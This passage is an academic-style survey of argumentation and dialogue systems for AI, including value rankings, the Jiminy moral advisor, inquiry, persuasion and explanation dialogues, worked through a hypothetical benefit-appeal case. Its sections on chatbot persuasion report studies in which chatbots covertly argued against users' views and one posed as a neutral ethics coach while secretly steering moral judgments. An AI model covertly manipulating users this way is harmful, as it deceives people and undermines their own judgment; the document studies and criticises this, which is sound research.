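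In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon put arguments about the ranking of values in the same framework as arguments about the action. Suppose Anna argues that a treaty on children's rights obliges the city to put her child's welfare first. Her argument does not dispute A's premises but stops A from defeating B, much like a judge's priority argument. The city could answer that the treaty does not cover housing benefit, or give a reason for the opposite ranking. Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that one can rewrite the extended framework as an ordinary one, so the usual methods still determine which arguments stand.

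Jaap Hage and Bart Verheij's Reason-Based Logic also treats the claim that some reasons outweigh others as a statement that needs support. Girle, Hitchcock and colleagues explain in *Decision Support for Practical Reasoning* that such a claim can be derived from premises like any other. The logic itself contributes very little to the weighing. It guarantees, for example, that if the reasons for an action already outweigh the reasons against it, another reason for it cannot change the result.

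Earlier decisions can also supply reasons for ranking one value above another. The board once let a family with a child keep its benefit despite a previous warning, so Anna could infer that the board ranks a child's welfare above fairness to taxpayers. But that claimant had also disclosed the income herself, so the board may have wanted to reward honesty. Real precedents can be just as ambiguous. In an English case of 1707, Keeble lured ducks to a pond he rented, and another man maliciously scared them away with guns. Keeble won, but researchers disagree about whether he won because his work was economically useful or because he was on his own land. In *Arguments About Values*, Verheij (2013) proposes a way to model arguments about which values a decision promotes or harms, so that people can dispute this step as well.

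### Settling conflicts before a machine acts

An autonomous machine may have to resolve a conflict between values before anyone can object. Jiminy is a design for a component that gives such a machine moral advice. Each group with a stake in the machine's behaviour supplies its norms in advance, and Jiminy builds arguments from them. The groups cannot send in their views for each decision because, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out, the machine may have to reason in real time.

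The early version in *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) relies on a ranking of values. In its example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The home can take no action, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The law's norms require it to call the police. Under the parents' norms, it should alert them but not the police. The manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report. The teenager's norm makes an exception for medical use, but an observation shows that the smoking is recreational. Two sets of arguments survive, one for calling the police and one against.

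Jiminy then compares the values behind the two sets. Suppose legality ranks highest and health lowest. Health belongs to both sets, because the parents and the law both appeal to it. Under one method of comparison, a set is at least as good as another if it can match each of the other's values with one that ranks at least as high. The set with legality wins, and the home calls the police. Under another method, a set is at least as good as another if each of its values ranks at least as high as some value in the other. Both sets pass this test because both contain health, so they tie. People who agree on how to rank single values may therefore get different advice if they compare sets of values differently.

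In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) rank the stakeholders only as a last resort. Jiminy first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments, taken together, already resolve the conflict. If they do not, it combines norms from different stakeholders into new arguments. If this also fails, it applies rules about whose norms take priority in the situation.

Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, describe a smart speaker that collects data and detects a threat. Its users want it to protect their privacy but also to report threats, while the manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission when there is a threat. The law requires businesses in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation, but only the manufacturer's norms state that a company registered in Norway counts as a business there. The duty to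 comply follows only when Jiminy combines the two sets of norms. To resolve the remaining conflicts, Jiminy gives the law priority over the manufacturer because the speaker collects data, and over the users because the speaker has detected a threat. As a result, the manufacturer has to obey the law, including the GDPR, and the speaker has to report the threat.

Liao, Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that ties can remain and that stakeholders must predict which situations will be morally sensitive. Pardo and colleagues add that stakeholders have no control over how Jiminy uses their norms. They propose a version in which a software representative of each stakeholder chooses its own arguments in a persuasion dialogue. This would be an improvement, but if the city used it, Anna's representative would probably represent claimants in general. Unless she could add to its arguments, nobody would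 mention that her child was in hospital the week the form was due.

### Does the framework only restate the disagreement?

If A and B are the only arguments, the framework does not bring anyone closer to a moral answer. The city cares more about taxpayers and Anna cares more about her child, so the framework shows only that each side accepts its own argument, which they already knew.

Further arguments can help by showing that a dispute depends on something people can check. With C and D included, whether people agree about Anna's benefit depends on eviction law, which a lawyer can look up. In a medical example from Atkinson and colleagues, three software agents discuss a patient at risk of blood clots. One proposes doing nothing, which costs least, and assumes that the patient's platelets are not very sticky. Another has the information that they are, and this defeats the proposal even for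 someone who ranks cost above safety. Such a person could make a new argument for doing nothing, but would have to admit accepting the risk of a clot to save money.

That seems a gain, but it depends on separating facts from values correctly. Since truth outranks every other value, nobody can reject a claim classified as factual by ranking another value higher. "The law forbids eviction within three months" is a claim about the law. "The child will be fine for three months" may sound just as factual, but it includes a judgement about what a child needs. If the city's program treated it as a fact, Anna could lose on a moral question that was never discussed. She should be able to challenge the classification as well as the claim.

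A ranking also leaves out how much is at stake. For an audience that puts fairness to taxpayers first, A resists B whether taxpayers stand to lose 4,000 euros or 4. Few people rank their values so rigidly. Atkinson and colleagues suggest recording how far an outcome promotes or harms a value on a scale from −1 to 1, but they still use the ranking to choose between conflicting arguments.

### When no ranking is shared

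If Anna is trying to persuade the board, the board's ranking is what matters. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that people accept an argument only if it succeeds on their own ranking, so a speaker may have to leave out the argument that convinced her. If the board puts fairness to taxpayers first, Anna should probably begin with the point about people who own up. If no argument works on the board's ranking, she has to try to change that ranking first. But in a deliberation, neither side's ranking has priority, and the participants look for one they can all accept.

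When people cannot resolve a conflict between rankings of rights, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest turning to the consequences. Anna and the city could look at what happened to other families who lost their benefit, and whether more claimants reported their income afterwards. This would help if the penalty achieved nothing. If it raised reporting a little and harmed some children, they would still have to weigh fairness against welfare.

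Searle argues that perfectly rational people with perfect information could still disagree, because they may hold different but reasonable values. Institutions deal with this by giving someone the authority to choose. For instance, advisers establish the facts, and a minister then decides between policies. Appeal courts typically have an odd number of judges, so a majority can decide even if the judges never agree. Between 2000 and 2018, almost a fifth of the cases before the US Supreme Court ended in a five-to-four decision, and the judges in the minority published their reasons too.

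The board may therefore rule against Anna simply because most of its members put fairness to taxpayers above her child's welfare. If so, it should state that ranking in its decision. Anna could then challenge the ranking in a higher court or ask the city council to change the rule.

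## Should the machine persuade the user or inquire with the user?

When Anna and the city are both trying to win, each has a reason to keep quiet about facts that help the other. Suppose an official knows that the mail room lost several letters in the month the form was due. In a persuasion dialogue he need not mention this, and Anna may never find out, but in an inquiry he should bring it up at once.

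### The case for inquiry

In *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, Modgil bases his case for dialogue on a theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. They think humans evolved reasoning to exchange arguments. Speakers need reasons to convince others, and listeners need to check those reasons to avoid being misled. People who reason alone therefore tend to collect support for what they already believe. People reason better together because they look for flaws in each other's arguments.

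The theory predicts this benefit only if the participants share an interest in finding the truth or the right decision. Anna wants her money back, so the theory supports an inquiry between her and the city only to the extent that both also want to know whether the city made a mistake.

Modgil also thinks dialogue could help machines act on human values. Other researchers have proposed that machines infer these values from people's behavior, but he objects that people often behave badly and are often unsure what is right. A model that watched harsh officials would learn to be harsh. In what he calls value deliberation, people and machines would argue about the ethical question, so somebody could object to the harshness.

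Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe persuasion dialogues as zero-sum, since one side's win is the other's loss, and consider them unsuitable for joint reasoning. Each player in a persuasion dialogue builds arguments alone and cannot attack their own, whereas an inquiry should let several people contribute to one argument and let speakers attack their own arguments. For example, Anna might point out that her receipt proves only that she posted an envelope. This could lose her the case before the appeal board, but in an inquiry it would help everyone see what they still need to find out.

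Their main example is an imaginary program, SocrAPP, talking to a user who wants abortion to be illegal. The program asks why, and she says that abortion ends a life early. It asks why that matters, and she supplies the missing premise that all humans have a right to life. The program then brings up a woman's right to choose. When the user replies that the right to life takes precedence, it asks why. It could also ask whether she supports the death penalty. If she does, she has contradicted herself, and she might respond by restricting the right to life to people who have not killed anyone.

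Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want the program to explore the user's moral reasoning without pushing her towards a particular view. Yet every question in the example challenges the same side of the debate. A program that questioned only opponents of abortion in this way would in effect promote the other side, even if it never made a claim.

They derive six requirements from their examples. The right-hand column applies each one to Anna's dispute.

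| Requirement | In Anna's dispute |
|---|---|
| Choose argumentation schemes and critical questions strategically | Ask about the receipt before asking about fairness and welfare |
| Help speakers complete arguments that have missing parts | When Anna says only that she has a child, ask how this bears on the penalty |
| Have schemes and critical questions for ethical reasoning | Ask whether the penalty violates anyone's rights |
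| Have schemes and critical questions for arguments about other arguments | Ask why fairness to taxpayers should outweigh a child's welfare |
| Guarantee that the result is logically correct even when people argue about preferences and values | Accept the city's claim only if its reasons for ranking fairness first also survive |
| Allow moves besides attack and support, and let participants change their beliefs | Show the official that he excused a similar claimant, and let him reconsider |

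Some practical evidence supports the third requirement. Modgil describes a system that helped doctors argue about which patients should receive donated organs. The general schemes were too vague to guide the doctors, so the designers had to write special ones about medical safety. As of 2024, researchers had met the six requirements only in part. One line of work handled incomplete arguments and another handled arguments about preferences, but nobody had combined them in an inquiry dialogue.

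### Finding what both sides know together

Black and Hunter's *An Inquiry Dialogue System* presents one of the few formal systems for inquiry with proofs about its results. They designed it with medicine in mind, where specialists know different things and should be willing to see their own arguments defeated. The system has two kinds of dialogue. In an argument inquiry, two participants try to build an argument that neither could build alone. In a warrant inquiry, they collect the counterarguments, the replies to those, and so on, to find out whether an argument survives. Participants can only open a dialogue, assert an argument or propose to close the dialogue, which ends when both propose this in succession.

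Suppose a rule in the city's handbook says that a claimant is not at fault if she posted the form in a month when the mail room lost letters. The official knows the rule and about the lost letters, and Anna knows that she posted the form. The official opens an argument inquiry about the rule, which creates a list of what they need to establish. Anna asserts that she posted the form. The official can then combine her statement with what he knows and assert the whole argument that she is not at fault.

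A warrant inquiry would also use the city's mail register, which records only a rent statement in Anna's envelope. In Black and Hunter's system, each belief has a preference level, and an argument is as strong as its weakest belief. As usual, a counterargument succeeds unless it is weaker than the part of the argument it attacks. If the two are equally strong, only an argument stronger than the counterargument can answer it.

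So if the register is exactly as credible as Anna's word, her argument that she posted the form fails. The argument that she didn't would also fail, because her word is an equally strong counterargument. The inquiry would support neither claim, and somebody would still have to decide who bears the burden of persuasion.

Black and Hunter judge their dialogues by comparing the conclusions with those of an ideal reasoner who has all the beliefs of both participants. A dialogue is sound if it reaches only conclusions that this reasoner would reach, and complete if it reaches all of them on the topic. They prove that every dialogue their system generates is sound and complete. Their standard is more demanding than Prakken's, which is based only on what the players have said. An earlier inquiry protocol by other researchers could end without finding an argument that the combined beliefs supported.

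Black and Hunter's dialogues give the same result as pooling everybody's beliefs at the start, but participants share only what could be relevant. Black and Hunter argue that pooling all beliefs may violate people's privacy or take too many resources.

The proofs require both participants to follow a strategy that selects exactly one move at each point. Software can do this, but Anna may forget something and the official may hide the lost letters. The argument in her favour would then be missing from the dialogue, and nobody could tell from the transcript. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that participants in an inquiry are honest and thorough, but that seems optimistic for a benefit dispute. Anna also takes a risk by being honest. If she mentions a second job while trying to remember when she went to the post office, the city may open another case against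 her.

### The case for opposed advocates

Legal procedure relies less on goodwill, since the board can learn more even when neither side cares about the truth. An advocate for Anna would demand the mail-room records because they might embarrass the city, and the city's lawyer would look just as hard for weaknesses in her story.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether opposed AI advocates help people judge disputed facts. The 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, decided whether claims about the disease were true. In 448 debates, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question both. In another 448 sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an answer chosen at random.

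| | Correct judgments before | Correct judgments after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Single adviser, when arguing for the right answer | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Single adviser, when arguing for the wrong answer | 60.9% | 37.4% |

The last two rows follow from the session counts that Rahman and colleagues give for each type of adviser. People did much better with a single adviser who was right than with a debate, but a wrong adviser talked them out of the right answer about half the time. Debate is therefore safer when people cannot tell which kind of adviser they have. If the city's program always defends the city's decisions, it will help Anna see the truth when the city is right but mislead her when the city is wrong.

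Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a session with one adviser. For sceptical judges the gap was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The claims had answers that experts had checked against scientific articles, and the judges had nothing at stake. The experiment supports hearing both sides about the lost form, but it doesn't show that debate would help the board weigh a child's welfare against fairness to taxpayers.

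### How easily chatbots change people's views

A machine that gives wrong advice is more dangerous if it is persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. In another experiment, an AI model increased charity donations, relative to a neutral chat, by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

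The models' advantage over human debaters seems to come mainly from volume. The models wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. A model limited to human length and speed did no better than coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

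The machine can produce more arguments than Anna can answer, which is a good reason to have a protocol. A rule of one short argument per turn would remove most of this advantage, and the right to ask why would let Anna test each premise. Mackenzie's rule that silence counts as acceptance would make things worse, because Anna would not have time to challenge every claim.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would not help Anna if she had already withdrawn her appeal.

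Covert persuasion has so far been much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

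Even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics, 40% of the covert chatbot's users never saw an argument about basic income. Those who did changed their views only slightly, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Users also rated the covert chatbot as a little more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Anna would not have the same protection. She would contact the city's chatbot specifically to discuss her benefit, so it could try to persuade her in every message. Her situation is closer to the single open conversation.

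In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. After rating four other acts, the participants chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

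| Average rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the change after the second rating was not statistically significant. High ratings also fell over the two weeks when the chat had been unrelated, so the chatbot may not have caused all of the lasting leniency. The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but five minutes of thinking about an act might be enough to make some people's judgments more moderate. The study didn't test for this, because nobody discussed an act with a chatbot that wasn't trying to persuade them.

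The most worrying part is the chatbot's instructions, which told it to act as an empathetic and neutral ethics coach, ask open questions, and never reveal which way it was steering. A user who saw only the transcript might well have taken the conversation for an inquiry. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets. Teng and colleagues conclude that people did not notice the influence, though ratings of likeability and convincingness are only indirect evidence of that.

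### A Socratic assistant

Some philosophers nevertheless want machines to question people about their moral views. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose an assistant that helps people reason better without making decisions for them. They reject machines that decide for us, partly because people disagree about which ethical theory the machine should follow and partly because we would lose practice in moral reasoning. They also reject assistants that work out what follows from a user's values, because the user would learn little and would seldom have cause to question those values.

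Their Socratic assistant would have no preset list of values, and the user would start the discussion and make the final decision. If an official said that Anna's benefit should stop because people who don't send forms are usually hiding something, the assistant could check whether the city's data supported this. It could ask what he meant by "hiding", point out gaps in his logic, and explain how the main ethical theories apply to the case. It could also warn him that he was tired or hungry, and help him carry out his decision. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?*, defends the same aim of strengthening people's ability to decide for themselves.

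Lara and Deckers discuss the objection that better reasoning may not change what people want. The official might see that Anna has the better argument and still stop her benefit to meet a target.

The assistant also probably could not be neutral. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent bias towards particular values, but their assistant would press users to be consistent, and they argue in the same paper that valuing consistency is itself a value judgment. Few people will mind a bias towards consistency, but the choice of which facts to check and which objections to raise matters more, as the abortion example and the Hong Kong chatbot both suggest.

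Users may also defer to the assistant. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen acknowledged that the adviser they proposed, which applies the user's values, might encourage this. A Socratic assistant makes the user do more of the reasoning, but someone who repeatedly loses arguments to it may stop trusting their own judgment, even if the final decision is formally theirs.

### Which dialogue for which dispute?

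Inquiry seems best for finding out what happened to the form, because Anna and the city each hold part of the evidence. The city would have to open its mail-room records and promise not to use Anna's answers against her in other matters. Otherwise, she would be better off with an advocate.

A Socratic assistant would be most useful before the hearing. It could help Anna find the premises missing from her case and make the official reconsider before he signs. The city should not provide Anna's assistant, and she should be able to ask it for the other side's best arguments.

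At the hearing itself, persuasion is appropriate because the board has to choose between two positions and benefits from hearing the strongest case for each. If the city uses a program as its advocate, Anna should have one of similar ability, and the protocol should limit how much either program can say at once.

If the same program takes part in more than one of these dialogues, it should tell Anna when it stops helping her look for the form and starts defending the city's decision, so she knows when to be careful about what she says.

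## How can a dialogue adapt to what the user knows?

Suppose a caseworker, a lawyer and Anna each ask the city's program why it stopped Anna's benefit. The caseworker has applied the 200-euro rule many times but has never seen Anna's file. Anna knows what she earned and that she posted the form, but she has never read the rule. The lawyer has read both the rule and the file and wants to know what the city means by "fault".

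| Who asks | What they lack | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Facts | Anna earned an extra 450 euros, and no form is on file |
| Anna | A rule | A missing form does not count against a claimant if it is not her fault |
| Lawyer | The city's vocabulary | The city calls a missing form the claimant's fault unless she can show that she posted it |

The caseworker's answer would not help Anna, who already knows that the form is missing but not that her receipt matters. Gaps in vocabulary are the hardest to notice, because people can misunderstand a sentence even when they recognize every word. Anna may think "on file" means that the form reached the building, while the caseworker uses it only for forms that somebody has scanned.

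### What does "why?" ask for?

Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, point out that the same person may ask "why?" to get either an argument or an explanation. An argument supports a claim that is in doubt, while an explanation helps someone understand a fact that both sides accept. For example, "the space shuttle Challenger exploded because a seal failed" is an explanation, since nobody doubts that it exploded.

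Their dialogue system has separate rules for challenges and requests for explanation. A player may challenge a statement only if the other player is committed to it and the challenger is not. A player may ask for an explanation of a statement only if both are committed to it. A program that misreads Anna's question could therefore harm her. She accepts that the city stopped her benefit, but not that it was right to do so. If she asks why stopping it was right and the program treats this as a request for an explanation, it in effect records her as agreeing with the city.

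The two kinds of answer also have to meet different standards. In one of Bex and Walton's examples, Allen argues that some old warehouses have architectural value because they give the town its character. Beth agrees that they give the town its character but asks why, and Allen says it is because of their architectural value. This is harmless as an explanation, since Beth already accepts the fact he is explaining, but it would be a circular argument if she doubted that fact. A city could escape the charge of circularity if it could present its arguments as explanations.

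When the context does not show which request a speaker is making, Bex and Walton recommend asking the speaker. The program could ask Anna whether she wants to know how the city reached its decision or doubts that the decision was right. It probably can't tell which she means from the logic of the answer alone. Dietz, Kakas and Michael (2024), in *Computational argumentation*, report that the legal theorists Rotolo and Sartor also think explanation and justification differ in how they are used, not in their structure.

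### Saying whether an answer helped

Walton had earlier designed a dialogue system for explanation. One participant, the explainer, states a fact that both accept, and the other, the explainee, asks for an explanation. The explainer offers one or admits to having none. After an explanation, the explainee says that it helped or asks for more.

*Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015) rebuilt this system on the model of Prakken's persuasion game. The explainee can now say that an explanation worked, name the part that did not make sense, or reject all of it. Both participants can return to earlier points. The system keeps a list of what the explainee does not yet understand. It adds a statement when the explainee asks for an explanation of it, and removes the statement when the explainee signals understanding. The dialogue succeeds if the list is empty at the end.

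The explainer may not use anything on this list to explain something else, which prevents circular explanations. If Anna has asked what "on file" and "registered" mean, the explainer cannot use either term to define the other.

After any attempted explanation, the participants can also switch to a persuasion dialogue about one part of it. For instance, someone who hears why coal is black may doubt that the earth is more than a million years old. The explainer must then defend that statement. If the explainer wins, the statement comes off the list of things not understood; otherwise it stays.

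This last rule treats understanding and agreement as the same thing. Anna could lose a dispute about the mail register without ever learning what a mail register is. She could also understand the city's explanation and still reject it, and the system would count the explanation as a failure. In *I understand, but*, Zaninello, Bodlović and colleagues are developing a finer classification of how people respond to explanations. The title is an example of a response that this system has trouble recording.

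People can also be wrong about whether they have understood. Arioua and Croitoru acknowledge this, but for simplicity they do not let explainees withdraw a claim to have understood. That would be a bad rule for Anna, who may reread the city's answer later and realise she had missed the point.

Walton's remedy was an examination dialogue, which tests whether the explainee has really understood (*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). The program could ask Anna what would happen if she proved that she had posted the form. People seldom test each other this way in ordinary conversation. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) derives a protocol from transcripts of real explanations, in which people simply confirmed that they had understood. A program that imitates those conversations would miss many misunderstandings.

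### Arguments with missing premises

Most everyday arguments are enthymemes, meaning they leave out a premise or even the conclusion. Xydis and colleagues describe models in which speakers omit what they assume to be common knowledge and listeners try to fill it in. This saves time, but it fails when the listener does not know the missing premise or supplies a different one.

A chapter by Andreas Xydis in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* describes a dialogue system with moves for repairing incomplete arguments. One participant can use "why" to ask for support for a premise, and the other supplies it with "because". Similarly, one can use "and so?" to ask what conclusion an argument is leading to, and the other answers with "hence". A speaker can also ask "what did you think I meant by that?" The listener replies with an interpretation, which the speaker confirms or corrects.

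In the following exchange, the city's program wrongly assumes that Anna knows about the exception for claimants who are not at fault.

| Move | Content |
|---|---|
| 1. The program asserts | The city stopped the benefit because Anna earned an extra 450 euros and no form is on file |
| 2. Anna asserts | She posted the form |
| 3. The program asks "and so?" | It expects her to say that the missing form is not her fault |
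| 4. Anna answers "hence" | Somebody at the city should look for the form again |
| 5. The program asks what she thought it meant | It refers to its statement that no form is on file |
| 6. Anna gives her interpretation | If the form is not there, the benefit stops, whoever is to blame |
| 7. The program corrects her | The benefit stops unless the missing form is not the claimant's fault, and the city has seen nothing to show that it isn't hers |
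| 8. Anna asserts | It is not her fault, and she has a postal receipt |

The program's first statement leaves out the question of fault, so Anna assumes a harsher rule than the real one and sees no point in mentioning her receipt. Her answer in move 4 is the first sign that she has misunderstood, since someone who knew about the exception would probably have used it. Move 6 makes the misunderstanding explicit. Without moves 5 to 7, the city would have searched for the form, found nothing and closed the case.

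Xydis proves that leaving out premises does not distort the result when the participants are honest, challenge each other's incomplete arguments, extend their own, and make every move available to them. Each move then has the same status as the complete argument its speaker had in mind. Anna can't be expected to do all this, but designers could at least require the program to ask her what she thought it meant before it closes the dialogue.

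### Reconciling two pictures of a decision

In a method called model reconciliation, a program tries to work out in advance what the user is missing. It compares its own knowledge with its model of the user, then supplies the statements that would make its decision understandable. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023) criticize this method because the model of the user may be wrong and the user gets only one explanation. Their framework, DR-Arg (earlier called DR-HAI), needs no such model and lets the user ask questions.

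It has two knowledge bases, KB_R for what the program knows and KB_E for what the user thinks the program knows. KB_E may be empty. Neither participant can see the other's knowledge base. KB_E does not hold the user's own views, so Anna can be sure that she posted the form while her KB_E records that the city thinks she did not.

A dialogue about a decision φ starts when φ follows from KB_R but not from KB_E. The goal is for φ to follow from KB_E as well. The user opens by asking about φ, and the participants then take turns choosing from four moves.

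| Move | Who may make it | When |
|---|---|---|
| query | User | A premise of the program's arguments does not follow from KB_E, and the user has not asked about it before |
| support | Program | The user has just asked about a statement, and the program has a new argument for it |
| refute | Both | The speaker has a new counterargument, which may use the other's earlier statements |
| understand | Both | The speaker has no other move left |

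Suppose Anna now knows the whole rule but thinks the city accepts that she posted the form. She asks why the city stopped her benefit. The program cites the extra income, the missing form and her fault. She refutes the claim about fault by saying that she posted the form. The program refutes this with the mail register, which lists only a rent statement in her envelope. She asks about the register, and the program replies that a clerk opened the envelope and noted its contents. She can continue until she has no more questions or objections. Then she signals that she understands, and the dialogue ends.

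The framework then updates KB_E. It adds the premises of the program's arguments, starting with the latest, and removes as few older statements as possible to keep KB_E consistent. It stops once the decision follows from KB_E. In Anna's case, it has to remove the statement that the city accepts her account of posting the form. She does not have to change her mind about what she did, so the final move is "understand" instead of "agree".

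Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every such dialogue ends and that every dialogue that ends is successful. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the update adds the program's premises to KB_E, and those premises imply the decision. In their example, the program cannot answer the user's last objection, and the update deletes part of it. This is reasonable if the user only wants to understand the program's reasoning. But an appeal board would want to hear about any objection the city could not answer, so the city should keep the objections on record.

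The definition of understanding also has a gap, because it requires only that the user can derive the decision. Before Anna learned about the exception, she thought that extra income and a missing form were always enough to stop a benefit. The decision follows from that belief, so by this definition she already understood it and there was nothing to reconcile, even though she didn't know what would defeat the decision.

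### Tests of the method

Vasileiou and colleagues measure how similar the two knowledge bases are by averaging two scores, one for the statements they share and one for the simple facts that follow from both. In their small illustration, the dialogue raised the similarity to 0.90, and a single explanation raised it only to 0.50. In larger simulations, the dialogue increased similarity by more than a single explanation did in 62 of 64 settings. But the longest dialogues averaged 556 moves, which is too many for a real claimant.

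They also tested the method on 97 people, who had to find out why a household robot called Roomie was offline. One group received a single explanation, based on what the program assumed they had learned from the introduction. The other group could choose from four prepared questions and stop whenever they liked. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions and rated their satisfaction.

| Group | People | Correct answers (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
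|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, stopped after one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, asked more than one question | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The difference is large, but it probably isn't all due to the dialogue. Each test question had four options, so somebody guessing at random would get one right on average. The first group did much worse than that, which suggests that the scenario or the explanation misled them. The four prepared questions also probably gave the second group information that the first group never saw. The study is good evidence against leaving information out based on a guess about what users know. To show that dialogue itself helps, a study would have to compare it with a written explanation containing the same information.

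Participants chose how many questions to ask, so those who asked more may have been more motivated from the start. All the participants had at least an undergraduate education, unlike many people who claim housing benefit.

### Modelling what the user believes and cares about

Persuasion programs need a different kind of user model. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, model which arguments a user believes and which concerns matter to that user. In one example, a student is reluctant to join a programme for giving up smoking. The student may expect to become anxious and lose too much weight, or to eat more and gain too much. The concerns are the same but the beliefs differ, and a health adviser has to guess which belief to address. In another example, a hospital fundraiser stops someone who looks like a professor. The professor may believe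 that the hospital funds both cancer research and hearing equipment, but probably cares more about research, so the fundraiser mentions the research.

The program chooses its arguments in much the same way. It has a graph of arguments and the attacks between them, and a user model based on data from other people. Before each move, it simulates many ways the dialogue could continue and looks for the argument most likely to lead to a good result, given the user's estimated beliefs and concerns. It updates these estimates as the user replies. In a trial with human participants, this program was more persuasive than one that didn't take their beliefs and concerns into account.

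Hadoux and colleagues want to predict how people respond to arguments. They chose not to compute which arguments stand under the grounded semantics, because some studies have found that such formal criteria predict people's responses badly. This choice makes sense for a predictive model. But if such a program persuades Anna to drop her appeal, this shows only that it found an argument that worked on her. The argument may have a good reply that she didn't think of.

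Users may also differ in how much opposition they want. Dietz and colleagues describe a study by Kilic and colleagues of what experts and non-experts expect from a digital health companion. Whether users accepted the companion could depend partly on how much it challenged or supported their attitudes.

### When each participant is an expert in something else

A caseworker, a lawyer and a mail-room supervisor might each know something relevant to Anna's case. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) presents a game for a similar situation in medicine, where specialists have to agree on a diagnosis. The game's 14 requirements come from 14 publications about how doctors communicate, and include letting experts pass on knowledge, giving everyone an equal say and making up for some participants' lack of assertiveness.

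The game splits "why?" into separate requests. Participants ask for an explanation when they accept a statement but do not see why it is true, a justification when they doubt the statement, and a clarification when they do not understand a term. Whoever receives a request must answer it before making any other move. The lawyer could ask the caseworker to clarify "on file" without seeming to dispute that the form is missing.

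Six final-year medical students tried the game in two groups of three. They generally found it useful, and one said that people would take requests for clarification less personally if the program prompted them. But half thought that asking a colleague to "justify" a diagnosis sounded aggressive and said they would never do it. The students did not care much about the differences between the three requests, as long as the other person understood what they wanted. This suggests that even trained people will not reliably choose the right label for a request, so a program for claimants should not depend on users doing so.

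The game has no move for saying "I disagree", which some of the students liked because it avoided deadlock. Like Mackenzie's game DC, it treats silence as consent, so any statement that nobody has challenged counts as agreed when the dialogue ends. Shaheen and colleagues illustrate the danger with a doctor who says a blood test is unnecessary but does not question the recommendation itself, so the test stays among the agreed recommendations.

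### When the user model is wrong

Any program that adapts to its users may misjudge them. If Anna's lawyer once used her account to ask a technical question, the program might infer that Anna knows the law and stop mentioning exceptions. The safest remedy is to start with few assumptions, as Vasileiou and colleagues do, and let the user's questions determine what to explain. They have also begun to work on using probabilities to estimate a user's knowledge from the dialogue. Anna should be able to see and correct such an estimate, such as a note saying "knows the exception for missing forms".

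### Simplification that hides grounds for appeal

A simple answer is often easier on the user than a complete one, but it can leave out the premise that a claimant needs to attack. DR-Arg prefers arguments with fewer premises. Suppose the city's program can argue either from the full rule, which includes the question of fault, or only from the premises that an official confirmed the decision and that confirmed decisions stand. It would choose the second argument because it has fewer premises, and Anna would learn nothing about her grounds for appeal.

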